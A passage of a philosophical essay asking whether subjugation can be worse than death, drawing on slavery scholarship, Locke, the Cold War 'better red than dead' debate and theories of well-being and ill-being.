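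In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), Orlando Patterson studied slave societies from ancient Greece to the Americas and found that people commonly thought of slavery as a substitute for death. The typical slave was someone whom an enemy could have killed in war, although others had escaped starvation or execution for a crime. On Patterson's account, the master suspended the death sentence rather than pardoning the slave, and only for as long as the slave accepted being powerless. Captives submitted because the alternative was immediate death, and slavery offered at least some more life.

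Patterson also used the suspended sentence to explain what he called "social death". Since a slave was alive only because the master allowed it, other people treated him as having no social existence of his own. He lost his honour and his recognised ties to his parents and ancestors, and had no claim to his children that a master had to respect. Slaves still loved their families and formed communities, but these ties had no legal force, so a master could break them whenever he liked.

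People who suffer social death, unlike the dead, can miss their families. A mother whose master has sold her children may grieve for the rest of her life, so the loss of recognised family ties can make a life worse than death. But much of that harm comes from actual separations and the fear of them. If the master never breaks up a family and nobody fears that he will, the harm is much smaller, though it may still matter.

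Whether a captive is better off alive does not depend on who put him in danger, because once the captor has won, the captive can no longer go back to his life before capture. He may still owe the captor nothing for sparing him. It may seem perverse to say that the captor gave him a life, since the captor created the danger, and a robber who decides not to shoot has not done his victim a favour. People born into slavery, however, had never been anyone's defeated enemies, so their masters could not even claim to have spared them.

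### Whether staying alive shows a preference

Unlike Hobbes, John Locke argues in *Of Slavery*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that people cannot make themselves slaves by agreement, because nobody has the right to take their own life and nobody can give away more power than they have. He makes an exception for someone who has forfeited his life by an act that deserves death. The person entitled to kill him may delay doing so and make him work instead. Locke says this does the man no injury, because whenever he finds "the hardship of his slavery outweigh the value of his life", he can resist his master and bring on the death he wants.

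Locke evidently thought that slavery can be worse than death for the slave. Ethics of Suicide's *John Locke* asks whether he also meant that such a slave no longer has a duty to stay alive, or was only observing what the slave could do. Either way, his remark suggests a test. If a slave can bring about his own death and does not, he must think his life is worth living. Millions of enslaved people lived on for decades, so on this test most of them preferred slavery to death.

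One problem with Locke's test is that a master may refuse to kill. Covey's interest in keeping his workers alive protected Douglass, but it would have hindered a slave who wanted to die. Suppose the rest of a man's life in slavery is worth −10 to him, and death counts as 0. If he resists, the master may kill him, or may keep him alive and punish him so harshly that the rest of his life is worth −50. Resistance is better for him only if the chance of being killed is above 80%. Below that, he does best to obey, even though his life is worse than death. Eleazar's captives who prayed for death would also fail the test, since they were alive only because the Romans would not let them die.

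People may also stay alive for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. Jacobs had children to protect. Others believe that God forbids suicide, as Josephus told his companions. Locke thought that people have no right to end their lives. A slave who followed this view would stay alive out of obedience to God, however bad slavery was, so his survival would not show that he was content with his life. Josephus's claim that every creature clings to life by instinct raises a further problem for the test, because if it is true, people will cling to bad lives as well as good ones.

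Survival is still some evidence. Some enslaved people had the means to die, no dependants and no religious scruple, and if most of them chose to live, they probably saw something in their lives worth keeping. How many people were in that position, and how often enslaved people killed themselves, are historical questions. But even a slave who freely chooses to go on living may not think that slavery is better than death, because he may be waiting for it to end.

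### The argument from hope

Someone can think subjugation worse than death and still have good reason to live through it. Suppose the rest of a captive's life is worth 100 to her in freedom and −10 in subjugation, and death is worth 0. Suppose also that release will come soon or not at all, and that its chance is *p*. Living on is then worth:

100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 10

This is positive when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a 20% chance of release, living on is worth 12, although she will most likely remain captive.

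A rule from Grotius gives the same answer. He said that an uncertain course is worth taking if the ratio of the chance of good to the chance of evil is greater than the ratio of the size of the evil to the size of the good. In this example the evil is a tenth as large as the good, so the chance of release must be more than a tenth of the chance of remaining a captive, which means it must be greater than one in eleven.

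The worse subjugation is, the higher the chance of release must be for living on to be better than death. If subjugation is worth −50, the chance must be above 33%, and if it is worth −100, above 50%. Delay also raises the threshold. If release would come only halfway through the rest of the captive's life, she would get half of the freedom and half of the subjugation, for a total of 45, and the original threshold of 9% would double to about 18%. With a 1% chance of immediate release, living on would be worth −8.9 to the captive in this example, so the mere possibility of release is not enough, though Seneca's caged Rhodian seemed to think it was.

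She can also hope to be treated better without being freed. If a kinder master would make her life worth 20, she breaks even at a one-in-three chance of getting one. This hope is less valuable than the hope of freedom, but it may be more realistic.

So far the captive has had to decide once for the rest of her life. If she will still be able to end her life later, the case for waiting is much stronger. Suppose her −10 comes from forty years at −0.25 each, and her country is negotiating a treaty that has a 5% chance of freeing her within the year. If she must decide now for all forty years, that chance is too low, and living on is worth −4.5. But if she can wait for the result and then decide again, she risks only one bad year, at −0.25, for a 5% chance of nearly the full 100, so waiting is worth about 4.6.

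Waiting also lets her find out what her life is like. A new captive may expect every year to be unbearable and discover that she has friends, work she can take some pride in, or a master who mostly leaves her alone. Because she could not undo a choice to die, she has reason to put it off while she is unsure.

Eleazar told his followers to act while their hands were free, because he expected that the Romans would not let them choose later. If he was right, surrender would have committed them to whatever the Romans had planned. For a man who expected captivity to be worth −200, the chance of release would have had to be above two in three for surrender to be better than death. The argument from hope that supports Josephus's surrender can therefore also support Eleazar, if his predictions were correct. They were only predictions, though, and the women who hid with the children judged the risk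 differently. Josephus does not say what became of them.

Captives may overestimate or underestimate their chances of a better life. A master gains from exaggerating those chances, since a captive who expects to earn her freedom will work harder and is less likely to run away. But people in despair can also overlook ways their lives might improve. Josephus, for example, at first expected the Romans to punish him. This is a reason not to treat a low estimate as zero, but it does not justify raising every low estimate to 20%.

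If there is no chance of release or better treatment, the argument fails. The captive's life is worth −10 however long she waits, as it would be under a cruel ruler that nobody could ever remove, such as a superintelligence with permanent control. Douglass likewise said that he preferred death to hopeless bondage. Anyone who defends living on in that case has to show that the −10 is wrong, and that a life with no prospect of freedom can still contain more good than bad. That would be very hard to show for a prisoner whom the Romans were torturing, but much easier for the woman in the test case, who can have reasons to live even without hope of freedom.

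## The Cold War dispute over surrender and nuclear war

Josephus and Eleazar argued over the lives of about a thousand people, but in the late 1950s Western writers began to ask the same question about everyone alive. The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs by then, and many people thought a war between them would destroy humanity. The slogan "better dead than red" meant that such a war would be preferable to Communist rule, and "better red than dead" meant the opposite.

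The French novelist Jean Giono had taken a similar position in 1937, before nuclear weapons existed. He asked what was the worst that could happen if Germany invaded France, and said he would rather be a living German than a dead Frenchman. He was much too hopeful. During the occupation, the Germans, helped by French police, deported about 75,000 Jews from France, and only a few thousand survived. But French people who disagreed with Giono could fight without endangering the human race, whereas people who fought a nuclear war because they preferred death to Communism would also kill people who did not share that preference.

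### Russell's lesser evil

In 1958 Bertrand Russell, who had just helped found Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, wrote that Communist domination would be "the lesser of two evils" if the only alternative were human extinction. He gave his reasons in "Liberty or Death?", a chapter of *Has Man a Future?* (1961).

Russell approved of Patrick Henry's slogan as Henry had used it. The colonists could not win without losing lives, so Henry's death might have helped free others. Russell thought a nuclear war could not free anyone. It might end the species or leave scattered bands of plunderers, and at best it would produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity. Even Herman Kahn, an American strategist who defended nuclear war in some circumstances, expected "disaster socialism" afterwards.

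Russell mainly argued that tyranny, unlike extinction, eventually ends. Even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies said, later generations could improve it, as people had reformed or overthrown past tyrannies. In the New Statesman's *Open Letter to Eisenhower and Krushchev* (1957), he had pointed out that attempts at world dominion always failed. Philip II reduced Spain to a minor power, Louis XIV exhausted France and led the way to the French Revolution, and Hitler "perished miserably".

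Suppose humanity has fifty generations to come, each worth 100 in freedom and −50 under a tyranny worse than death. If the tyranny lasts four generations, the total is 4 × (−50) + 46 × 100 = 4,400, whereas extinction gives 0. On these figures, submission is better than extinction unless the tyranny lasts more than 33 generations, or about 800 years. Yet everyone in the first four generations would have been better off dead. So Russell could be right that submission is better for humanity than extinction, even if subjugation is worse than death for every person who lives through it.

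The calculation counts the good lives of people not yet born as a reason to avoid extinction, which some philosophers would reject. Russell accepted this reason, although he wrote that most people since the invention of agriculture had lived in hardship and excessive toil. He thought the species worth preserving mainly for the knowledge, art and love it might yet achieve.

Russell had once been willing to fight an atomic war to prevent world tyranny. Lackey (1984) recounts in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* that in October 1945 Russell said he would prefer "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. Over the next three years he repeatedly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He reasoned that a short war while only one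 side had the bomb would be better than a much larger war later.

That reasoning depended on overestimating American strength. The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945 and no more than fifty in 1948, and Lackey thinks the war would have produced a massacre in Russia followed by a Soviet occupation of Western Europe. But Russell did not contradict himself when he changed his mind. By 1958 a single bomb could be about a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, so he could consider war much worse than before without changing his view of tyranny.

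### Hook's reply

Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and fierce critic of Communism, debated Russell in the magazine The New Leader in 1958. In *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium in Partisan Review, Hook (1962) repeated his conclusion from those debates that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He thought that offering to disarm unilaterally would only encourage the Soviet government to refuse any reasonable agreement. He also thought surrender would not guarantee survival, because a nuclear-armed China might later quarrel with the Soviet Union and the West could end up "both Red and Dead".

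Hook also explained why a worldwide Communist tyranny might be hard to overthrow. Resistance movements under Hitler could look to countries that were still free, but under world Communism no free countries would remain. A government with the world's only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels. The people who had urged surrender to avoid destruction would then have the same reason to urge the rebels to give themselves up.

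Russell's examples of failed empires came from a world in which every tyrant had rivals, so they do not show that a ruler without rivals would fail too, although the French Revolution shows that a regime can also collapse from within. The Soviet Union ended in 1991, but it had a rich and well-armed rival in the West. Hook had hoped for something like this. He wrote that the existence of a strong free society would unsettle the Soviet regime, and that the Soviet people might in time win their own freedom.

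Some of Hook's opponents said that Soviet rule had become milder since Stalin's death. Hook replied that this made no difference to their argument, because if extinction is the greatest evil, they would have to surrender to Stalin as readily as to his successor, Khrushchev. He was right about a choice between certain extinction and certain Communist rule. But governments were choosing between risks, as another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* pointed out, and the character of the regime matters a great deal to that choice.

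Suppose the harm of extinction is 100, of life under a Stalin 80, and of life under a Khrushchev 20. If disarming lowers the chance of extinction by ten percentage points and raises the chance of Communist rule by thirty, it reduces the expected harm from extinction by 10. It also increases the expected harm from Communist rule by 24 under a Stalin or 6 under a Khrushchev. Disarming is therefore worthwhile only if the milder ruler is in charge, even though extinction is worse than life under either.

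Hook's best-known objection concerns the people who died fighting Hitler. He asked why they should have fought if they had foreseen that the survivors would surrender to another brutal despotism. They could complain that others had expected them to die resisting evils that the survivors found "perfectly tolerable to live under". Hook concluded that anyone who defended the war against Hitler and also urged surrender to the Kremlin was mocking the dead.

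Russell replied that the soldiers who died fighting Hitler left behind people who could live in freedom, while a nuclear war would leave nobody free. Someone who submits to avoid extinction also need not find tyranny tolerable. Hook's objection is stronger against people who would accept any terms to stay alive, but he accuses them of disloyalty to the dead, which does not show that their own lives under Communism would be worse than death.

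Christianity Today (1958), an American evangelical magazine, made a similar complaint under the heading "The Flight From Martyrdom". It saw Russell's view as a new low in moral expediency. Christians had honoured martyrs for refusing to save themselves by doing wrong, but a martyr accepts her own death without imposing death on her neighbours.

Hook also pointed out that some of his opponents contradicted themselves. They said that life under any conditions is better than non-existence, but warned that the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead. If survivors could reasonably envy the dead, some lives are worse than death. An opponent could consistently say that dying slowly of radiation sickness is worse than death and living in Communist Poland is not. But that judgement depends on what each life contains, so she would have to give up the claim that survival is always better.

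### One person's death and everyone's

Irving Kristol, an American editor of the magazine Encounter, denied that the bomb had changed the question. Worldview's May 1958 editorial *The Quick and the Dead* describes his argument that people killed by nuclear weapons would be "neither more nor less dead" than those who died in earlier battles. He asked whether it could ever be better to have no world than to have certain kinds of world.

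The editorial replied that this is never possible, and that a man may choose to die only so that others can live. The first claim is too strong, because a world in which everyone was tortured forever would surely be worse than no world at all. But Kristol's comparison leaves out what happens to everyone else. A soldier killed in battle may lose as much as a victim of nuclear war, but other people outlive him, remember him and perhaps benefit from what he did.

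Hannah Arendt, a German-born political philosopher who had fled the Nazis, made the same distinction in the Partisan Review symposium. Arendt (1962) wrote that risking one's own life for the life and freedom of one's country and posterity is very different from risking the existence of the human species. A sacrifice for posterity requires that some people survive, and if the whole species died, nobody would be left to have the freedom it died for.

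Hook rejected the idea that right and wrong lose their meaning if nobody survives. By that reasoning, he said, any bestial conduct would be allowed in the rush for the lifeboats once all hands seemed lost. He was right that people on a sinking ship should still behave decently. But decency there means giving up one's own place in a lifeboat, which does not justify killing other people in a nuclear war because of who governs them.

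Millions of people in India and Africa wanted no part in the quarrel, and Russell asked what right opponents of Communism had to kill them over it. Children in the warring countries had not chosen to die either. Garnet's opponents at Buffalo had worried about urging enslaved people to risk their lives, but the enslaved could refuse his advice, whereas nobody could refuse to take part in a nuclear war that reached them.

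McMahan (1986) later pointed out that "better red than dead" might express only a personal preference about whether life under Soviet domination would be worth living. He thought such a preference would be an absurdly narrow basis for judging nuclear policy by its consequences. Someone could prefer her own death to Communist rule and still think it monstrous to risk a nuclear war, or expect to live happily under Communism and still think her country should take some risk of war to keep her grandchildren free.

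### Arendt and Jaspers on total rule

Arendt thought both slogans were useless and compared choosing between them to trying to square the circle. She traced "better dead than red" to an ancient belief that slaves are not human, so that people who lose their freedom also lose their human nature. She said that nobody now believes this, least of all the liberals who were using the old formula.

Arendt was partly right, since Cicero's remark that a slave has no life at all fits her description. Hook came close to the same idea when he described the defendants at Stalin's show trials as "brain-washed creatures who once were men". But Douglass said that he would prefer death to hopeless bondage, and he plainly did not think that enslaved people had stopped being human. People can therefore think slavery is worse than death without holding the belief she rejected.

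Arendt was just as critical of the reverse slogan, "better red than dead". She wrote that an old truth that has ceased to apply "does not become any truer by being stood on its head". In her view, saying the slogan amounted to signing one's own death sentence before anyone had passed it.

Arendt also suspected that neither side meant what it said. She suspected that those who said "better dead than red" privately thought the losses might be smaller than people feared and civilisation would survive, while those who said "better red than dead" privately thought slavery would not be so bad, human nature would not change and freedom would not vanish forever. She called this "reckless optimism on both sides". In her view, one side was ready to count losses in the hundreds of millions, and the other had forgotten the concentration and extermination camps. In *On Revolution*, Arendt (1963) repeated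 the charge more sharply, accusing both sides of bad faith.

Arendt denied that slaves lose their humanity, yet she criticised people for assuming that human nature would survive Communist rule. She may have thought that a modern regime could do more damage than an ancient master. A Roman owner could beat a slave and sell his children, but he had no secret police to arrest anyone the slave confided in. If total rule could destroy people's capacity to think and act for themselves, it might take away their humanity, as the ancients wrongly believed slavery did.

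The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, Arendt's former teacher, considered total rule and the bomb comparable threats. He thought the bomb threatened life itself and total rule threatened everything that makes life worth living. Taken literally, this means that total rule would remove what is good in life and leave its value at about zero, though the terror and pain of the camps could push it lower. Even so, the two dangers would be equally bad for humanity only if total rule covered the whole world and never ended.

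### What people told the pollsters

During the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union was trying to force Western troops out of the city, Gallup asked the British public to choose between Communist rule and nuclear war. Time magazine gives the question as "Would you rather be Red than dead?" and calls it loaded. 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war over Communist subjugation, and 48% refused to answer. Only one person in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war.

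Americans answered very differently. According to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibition about civil defence, 82% of Americans polled in 1961 preferred nuclear war to Communism. The exhibition does not name the pollster or give the question's wording, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap between the countries. Geography may also have mattered. Britain was small, close to the Soviet Union and host to many American air bases, and Russell thought a Soviet reprisal could exterminate its population within an hour.

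The British poll allows a rough check on Arendt's suspicion that people who chose war secretly expected to survive it. In Britain, 21% chose war, but only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% chose war without thinking they had a good chance of surviving it. Some months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, only 5% of Americans told Gallup that their own chances of surviving would be "very good". But Arendt was writing about hopes for civilisation, and people may expect to die while assuming that their country will recover.

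These polls are weak evidence about whether people thought Communist rule would be worse than death for them. Someone who chooses war may want to protect his children or deter an attack. As with a revolt, it can also make sense to risk death to avoid a life that is still worth living. People also knew that their answer to a pollster would not start a war. The 48% who refused to choose may have responded most sensibly. Irving Howe, an American socialist critic who also contributed to the symposium, dismissed both slogans and thought it pointless to choose in advance while there were still ways to avoid the choice.

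### Different forecasts and a single life

Much of the dispute was about what would happen. Hook expected military readiness to prevent war, while Russell thought that years of nuclear alerts would make an accidental war almost certain. They also disagreed about whether anyone could bring down a Communist world government. One contributor to *The Cold War and the West* doubted that such a government was possible, since Khrushchev could not even control China or Albania. The same contributor thought that 180 million Americans could lose their freedom only from within.

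People who expect different things from life after surrender can disagree about whether to surrender even if they agree about which lives are worth living. One person may say death is better because they imagine a labour camp, while another may disagree because they imagine a dull office job and a censored newspaper. If they discussed both lives in detail, they might rank them in the same order.

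The anti-Communists' attitude to people already living under Communism suggests that they did not think such rule was always worse than death. By 1961 about a third of humanity lived under Communist governments. If all those people had been better off dead, a war that killed them would have benefited them. But Hook counted "the loyalty of the nations they hold captive" among the Kremlin's weaknesses and looked forward to their freedom. He seems to have thought their lives worth saving, at least while they had some hope of release.

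Russell's hope, however, was for humanity. Like the conquered peoples Grotius wrote about, humanity can outlast a tyranny even if its individual members do not. A Russian who was thirty at the time of the 1917 revolution would have had to live to 104 to see the end of the Soviet Union.

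## Whether being unfree can harm a person who does not suffer

Suppose both sides in the Cold War dispute had agreed that surrender would bring no labour camps, informers or fear. Anyone who still thought surrender was worse than death would have had to believe that having a master is bad enough by itself to outweigh everything good in a life. The obvious objection is that dying would not make a person free either.

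If subjugation is only a privation, meaning the lack of something good, it cannot make living worse than dying. A dead woman lacks freedom as completely as a subjugated one, and also lacks friends and books. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, quotes the philosopher Wayne Sumner for the principle that privations can lower a life's value to zero but not below it.

Woodard distinguishes a privation from a robust bad by imagining a feature of someone's life replaced with a neutral one, which in itself makes the life neither better nor worse. When Laila breaks her arm, replacing the pain with something neutral would improve her life, so the pain is a robust bad. When Ash loses his sense of taste for a day and gets no pleasure from his chocolate, replacing the missing pleasure with something neutral would not improve his life, so he has only missed a good. The objection succeeds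 if subjugation is a privation, like Ash's missing pleasure, and fails if it is a robust bad, like Laila's pain. Even if the objection fails, the woman in the test case would not necessarily be better off dead, just as Laila may still be having a good day despite her pain.

Philosophers used to say little about robust bads because they assumed that anyone who knew what was good for people could easily work out what was bad for them. *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (Kagan 2014) argued that this assumption is mistaken. Whether subjugation can be a robust bad therefore depends on which theory of well-being is right and how it extends to bads.

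### Pleasure, desire and aversion

For a hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only good and pain the only bad, subjugation without suffering contains nothing bad. Heathwood (2022) argues in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* that hedonists should also count nausea, dizziness and an itch one can't scratch as bad, since these are unpleasant without being painful. But the woman in the test case has no unpleasant experiences of her master either, so a hedonist must say that her life is as good as that of an equally happy free woman. Many people will take this as a reason to reject hedonism, but rejecting it only lets them say that she has lost something.

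Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Most of them have also held what Heathwood calls the frustration view, that it goes badly when she wants something and doesn't get it. Kagan objected that in that case she has only missed out on something good. Heathwood replies by comparing two cloudy days. On the first, you don't care whether the sun shines, so the weather is neither good nor bad for you. On the second, you want sunshine. The second day seems worse for you than the first, and since the first is neutral, the second must contain something bad for you.

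The reply applies to the objection about the dead. A dead woman has no master and no longer wants anything, so she is like the person who doesn't care about the weather. A living woman who has a master and wants not to have one is like the person hoping for sun, so her position could be worse than neutral even though neither woman is free.

Heathwood nevertheless prefers the aversion view, on which the bad is disliking something that is the case. One of his reasons is that frustrated desires cannot be the only bad. A very simple creature might dislike a smell but be unable to form the thought of its absence. It cannot want the smell to stop, so it has no frustrated desire, yet it is plainly badly off. To test whether frustrated desires are bad at all, he imagines a traveller on a Scottish train who hears a rumour of free beer. She would love a beer but won't mind if the rumour is false, and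 it turns out to be false. Heathwood finds this case difficult, but tentatively concludes that nothing bad has happened to her.

The frustration and aversion views disagree about people who would like to be free but do not mind having a master. The family in Jacobs's book who refused their owner's offer of freedom may have been such people. On the frustration view, any unmet wish they had for freedom would have made their lives slightly worse, but on the aversion view it would not have, as long as they did not dislike being owned.

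Desire theorists usually count only what people want or dislike for its own sake. Most people who dislike having a master dislike it because of what he might do. A desire theorist would count the beatings and separations, but not the dislike of having a master. Addison's Cato is different because he seems to hate being ruled in itself, even by a kind ruler.

On the aversion view, a woman who felt as Cato did could have a life worse than death if her aversion were strong enough, but it is less clear that she would be free of suffering. Heathwood thinks that the aversions relevant to well-being are felt, so a person who is averse to something is put off by it. He also thinks that the thing disliked must be real, so a woman who wrongly believed that she had a master might feel the same distaste without being harmed in this way. But if the first woman's aversion were strong enough to outweigh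 her friendships, her books and every other pleasure, it would be hard to distinguish from misery. A weaker, calmer aversion would better fit the test case of a person who does not suffer, but it would outweigh less of what is good in her life.

On the aversion view, a master could also remove the harm by changing the woman's attitude. If he teaches her to enjoy having him in charge, the view implies that her life has improved. Garnet called it the highest crime to make a person contented with slavery. Desire theorists can agree that it is a crime, but they have more trouble explaining how the contented person is worse off.

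### What is the opposite of freedom?

On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whatever they feel about them. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) lists loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. A defender of such a list can say that subjugation is bad for someone who does not mind it, but has to explain why subjugation is more than a lack of autonomy.

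Kagan similarly asked what makes a life worse in the way that knowledge makes it better. False belief is a better candidate than the natural answer, ignorance. Heathwood points out that even the best-informed person will never know infinitely many truths, so if each piece of ignorance were bad, everyone's life might be infinitely bad, which is absurd. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, reports that Kagan thought it worst to believe something false against the evidence, and that he considered this state bad for a person in its own right.

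Heathwood explains the difference by distinguishing the opposite of a thing from its absence. Being short is the opposite of being tall, while a person of average height merely lacks tallness. Similarly, a stone is ignorant of everything but has no false beliefs.

The opposite of freedom may be subjugation, a relation to somebody who holds power over you. Stones and corpses are not free, but they have no master. A castaway alone on an island has no master either, and he also lacks freedom in Pettit's sense, which requires security among other people, so he would be neither free nor subjugated. If this is right, a subjugated person has something bad in her life that a dead person does not, which answers the objection that the dead are not free either.

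Sumner's principle would still be true but would not settle the question. Woodard mentions that the absence of some goods may always bring a bad with it, and suggests that lacking tranquillity may mean being disturbed. Similarly, among people who live together, lacking freedom may mean being in somebody's power, while a dead person lacks freedom without being in anyone's power.

Subjugation could therefore be a robust bad, but none of this shows that it is one. Some goods have no opposite. Heathwood gives the example of having children, which Parfit thought might be good for people. Mathison thinks autonomy is also a good with no bad opposite. He distinguishes three ways of scoring it. Complete autonomy might be worth 100 and its complete absence 0, or autonomy might be worth 0 and its absence −100, or the scale might run from 50 down to −50. We can't tell which scale is right just from the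 fact that more autonomy is better than less, because that is true on all three.

Mathison uses examples to test whether a lack of autonomy is bad in itself. Truman, in the film *The Truman Show*, is happy although other people manipulate his whole life and prevent him from leaving his town. The Epsilons in *Brave New World* are generally happy and have almost no autonomy. Mathison judges that all of them have lives worth living, but he admits this does not prove that their lack of autonomy is neither good nor bad for them, since their happiness could outweigh something mildly bad. Examples with suffering do not settle the question either, because the suffering could explain why the life seems bad. He also tries to imagine a person with no enjoyment, knowledge or achievements, varying only how autonomous the person is, but he has no clear opinion about such a life.

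Mathison ultimately relies on his sense that most of the harm in slavery comes from suffering, and that people mistake the wrongness of controlling someone for harm to the person controlled. A doctor who treats a patient without her consent, for example, may seriously wrong her without making her much worse off. He concedes that he has no answer to anyone who insists that a lack of autonomy is mildly bad in itself, but he thinks this makes little difference.

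A republican could object that autonomy is the wrong thing to measure. The woman in the test case makes her own decisions every day, so she is far more autonomous than an Epsilon, yet she is completely subjugated. Mathison would probably be unmoved. He argues that it makes no difference to a person's well-being whether she loses control of her life to addiction or to another person, and that it would be strange if it did. The republican can answer that having a master is a relation to another person and not just one way of losing control. Someone whose supposed friend secretly despises her seems to have something bad in her life that a merely lonely person does not.

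Another example helps to limit the size of the harm, though it cannot show whether subjugation is a robust bad. Suppose the woman's master dies abroad without heirs, and for a year nobody finds out. She spends that year exactly as she spent the one before. If the second year is better for her, either she has gained some of the good of freedom or she has escaped something bad, and it is hard to tell which. But subjugation cannot have harmed her by more than the whole difference between the two years. For the first year to have been worse than death, the master's unnoticed death would have to be worth more to her than all her friendships, pleasures and reading in that year. Some unnoticed differences do matter a great deal, as in the case of Nagel's brain-injured man, who lost most of his mind, but this woman has gained only the absence of a power that nobody was using.

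### Rice's doubts about such bads

Rice has also argued that objective list theorists should not pair their goods with opposing robust bads, at least in several important cases. In his view, false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects do not directly make a life worse. They may have bad effects, contain bad elements such as pain, or keep someone from getting something good. Subjugation is not among these cases, so applying his reasons to it extends his argument.

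One of his methods is to compare cases with and without the supposed bad. For subjugation, that means comparing the year before the master's unnoticed death with the year after. This comparison is unlikely to end the dispute, because people who see little difference between those years will side with Rice, while a convinced republican will see a large one.

He also considers whether the supposed bads could make a life negative overall. It would be very odd to say that a man was better off dead because he believed falsehoods about history and astronomy, however many he believed. It seems just as odd to say this of a comfortable person because he lives under a harmless master. This is a good reason to doubt that subjugation is a large bad, though it could still be a small one.

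Rice's remaining argument, that failure and false belief are a normal part of pursuing good things, is harder to extend to subjugation. Scientists often reach the truth by testing false theories, and most people who achieve anything difficult fail at it first. Subjugation is not a normal part of becoming free in the same way. Douglass learned much about freedom from lacking it, but people can be free without ever having had a master. So there is more reason to treat subjugation as a robust bad than to treat failure or false belief as one, even if the other arguments suggest that subjugation is a small one.

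### Freedom as a condition of other goods

Freedom might also matter because it makes other things valuable. The philosopher Will Kymlicka, whom Mathison quotes, says, "My life only goes better if I am leading it from the inside". On a strong version of this view, friendship, pleasure and knowledge don't benefit a person unless she is living by her own choices and values. That would explain Cicero's claim that a slave has no life at all.

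If subjugation cancels the value of everything else in the woman's life, her life is worth zero. It cannot be worth less than that, because cancelling the good things in a life does not add anything bad to it.

The result is different for anyone who feels even slight pain. Mathison argues that conditions on what makes a life good are often implausible as conditions on what makes it bad. Pain is a clear example, since a slave's toothache is as bad for him as anyone else's is for them. If subjugation cancelled his goods but not his pains, a single toothache would make his life bad overall, however happy he was otherwise. Nearly everyone who ever had a master would then have been better off dead. This is by far the easiest way to conclude that subjugation is worse than death, but it condemns too many lives to be plausible.

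The view is also implausible when applied to goods. Mathison mentions a professional athlete who plays only for money and thinks the game has no value. If he breaks records, his achievements still seem to make his life better. A patient whose doctor never asked for her consent can still be glad to return to her normal life. Jacobs wrote that a mother had something to live for "even in fetters", and she would have been wrong if subjugation cancelled every other good.

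In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz held that autonomy has value only when a person uses it to pursue something good, so its value depends on other goods and not the other way round. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds even this too strong. On Raz's view, the woman's friendships would keep their value under a master, and any autonomy she still had would be valuable because she uses it well.

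Raz thought that autonomy is necessary for a good life in some societies. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes his remark that where the surroundings support autonomy, "there is no other way to prosper". In a modern city, a person has to choose a career, a home and a partner, and someone who cannot make these choices will probably do badly. But Raz did not think this was true of every society. Where custom settled most of these matters for everyone, a person might live well without much autonomy. Even where autonomy is necessary, a person who fails to prosper without it may still have a life worth living.

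### The story of a whole life

So far we have valued the woman's remaining years by what each one contains. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) rejects this approach. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins in success and ends in misery. Even if the good and bad moments add up to the same total, most people would think the life that improves is better. He thinks this is because later events change the meaning of earlier ones, so whether years of struggle were a good investment or a waste depends on whether they led to success.

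Velleman says that deciding when to die is more like deciding how to end a story than like deciding when to cash in one's chips. So a person can be rationally willing to die even if she has several good weeks or months ahead. Some events may damage the story of a life so badly that no number of pleasant days makes up for them. Someone who spent forty years defending a republic could think that spending his last ten as the contented guest of the man who destroyed it would ruin the story of his life.

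*Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) draws a related distinction between making the rest of a dementia patient's life as pleasant as possible and making his life as a whole better. Dworkin later used the term "critical interests" for a person's interests in what The Spectator (1993) describes as the point, shape or meaning of his whole life. A patient who always hated the thought of burdening his family may now be happy to do so, and his present happiness may conflict with the life he wanted to have led.

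This argument applies mainly to people who were once free. Dworkin sets aside someone who "always has been demented", because such a patient has no earlier competent life to consider. Someone born into subjugation likewise has no earlier free life to consider. Her life story may be a poor one because another person could always have overruled her, but that was true from the beginning, so another pleasant year doesn't make it a story of decline. The average theory had a similar result. Almost everyone in American slavery was born into it, so the whole-life argument could not support a general claim that they were better off dead.

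Even for people who were once free, the argument is less decisive than it looks. Velleman thinks that people have an interest both in how each moment goes and in how their life goes as a whole, and that neither automatically overrides the other. The defeated republican's ten years could be good for him day by day but bad for his life as a whole, so there may be no single answer to whether he would be better off dead.

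Later events may also change the significance of a period of subjugation in a person's life. Velleman says that when someone learns from a misfortune, its place in their life redeems it, so it is no longer just a loss to set against later gains. Douglass and Jacobs both escaped slavery and wrote books that used their experience of it as evidence against it. If they had died before escaping, their lives would have ended in slavery. So as long as release is possible, concern for one's life as a whole can be a reason to go on living.

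People also change their minds about what would spoil their lives. A free man may swear that he would rather die than live under a conqueror, then find after a year that he wants to live. Dworkin discusses a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions and then pleads for one. Dworkin thinks doctors should respect the plea as a new decision if the man is still competent, but follow the earlier document if an accident has deranged him. By the same reasoning, a competent captive can take back his oath, unless the conqueror made him want to live by drugging him or damaging his mind.

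### One comfortable life under each theory

Scoring the test case numerically shows how much these theories differ. *Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) describes the usual way of scoring a life with many kinds of goods, in which good things add to a person's overall score and bad things subtract from it. Pummer's list of goods includes friendship, freedom and mint chocolate chip ice cream.

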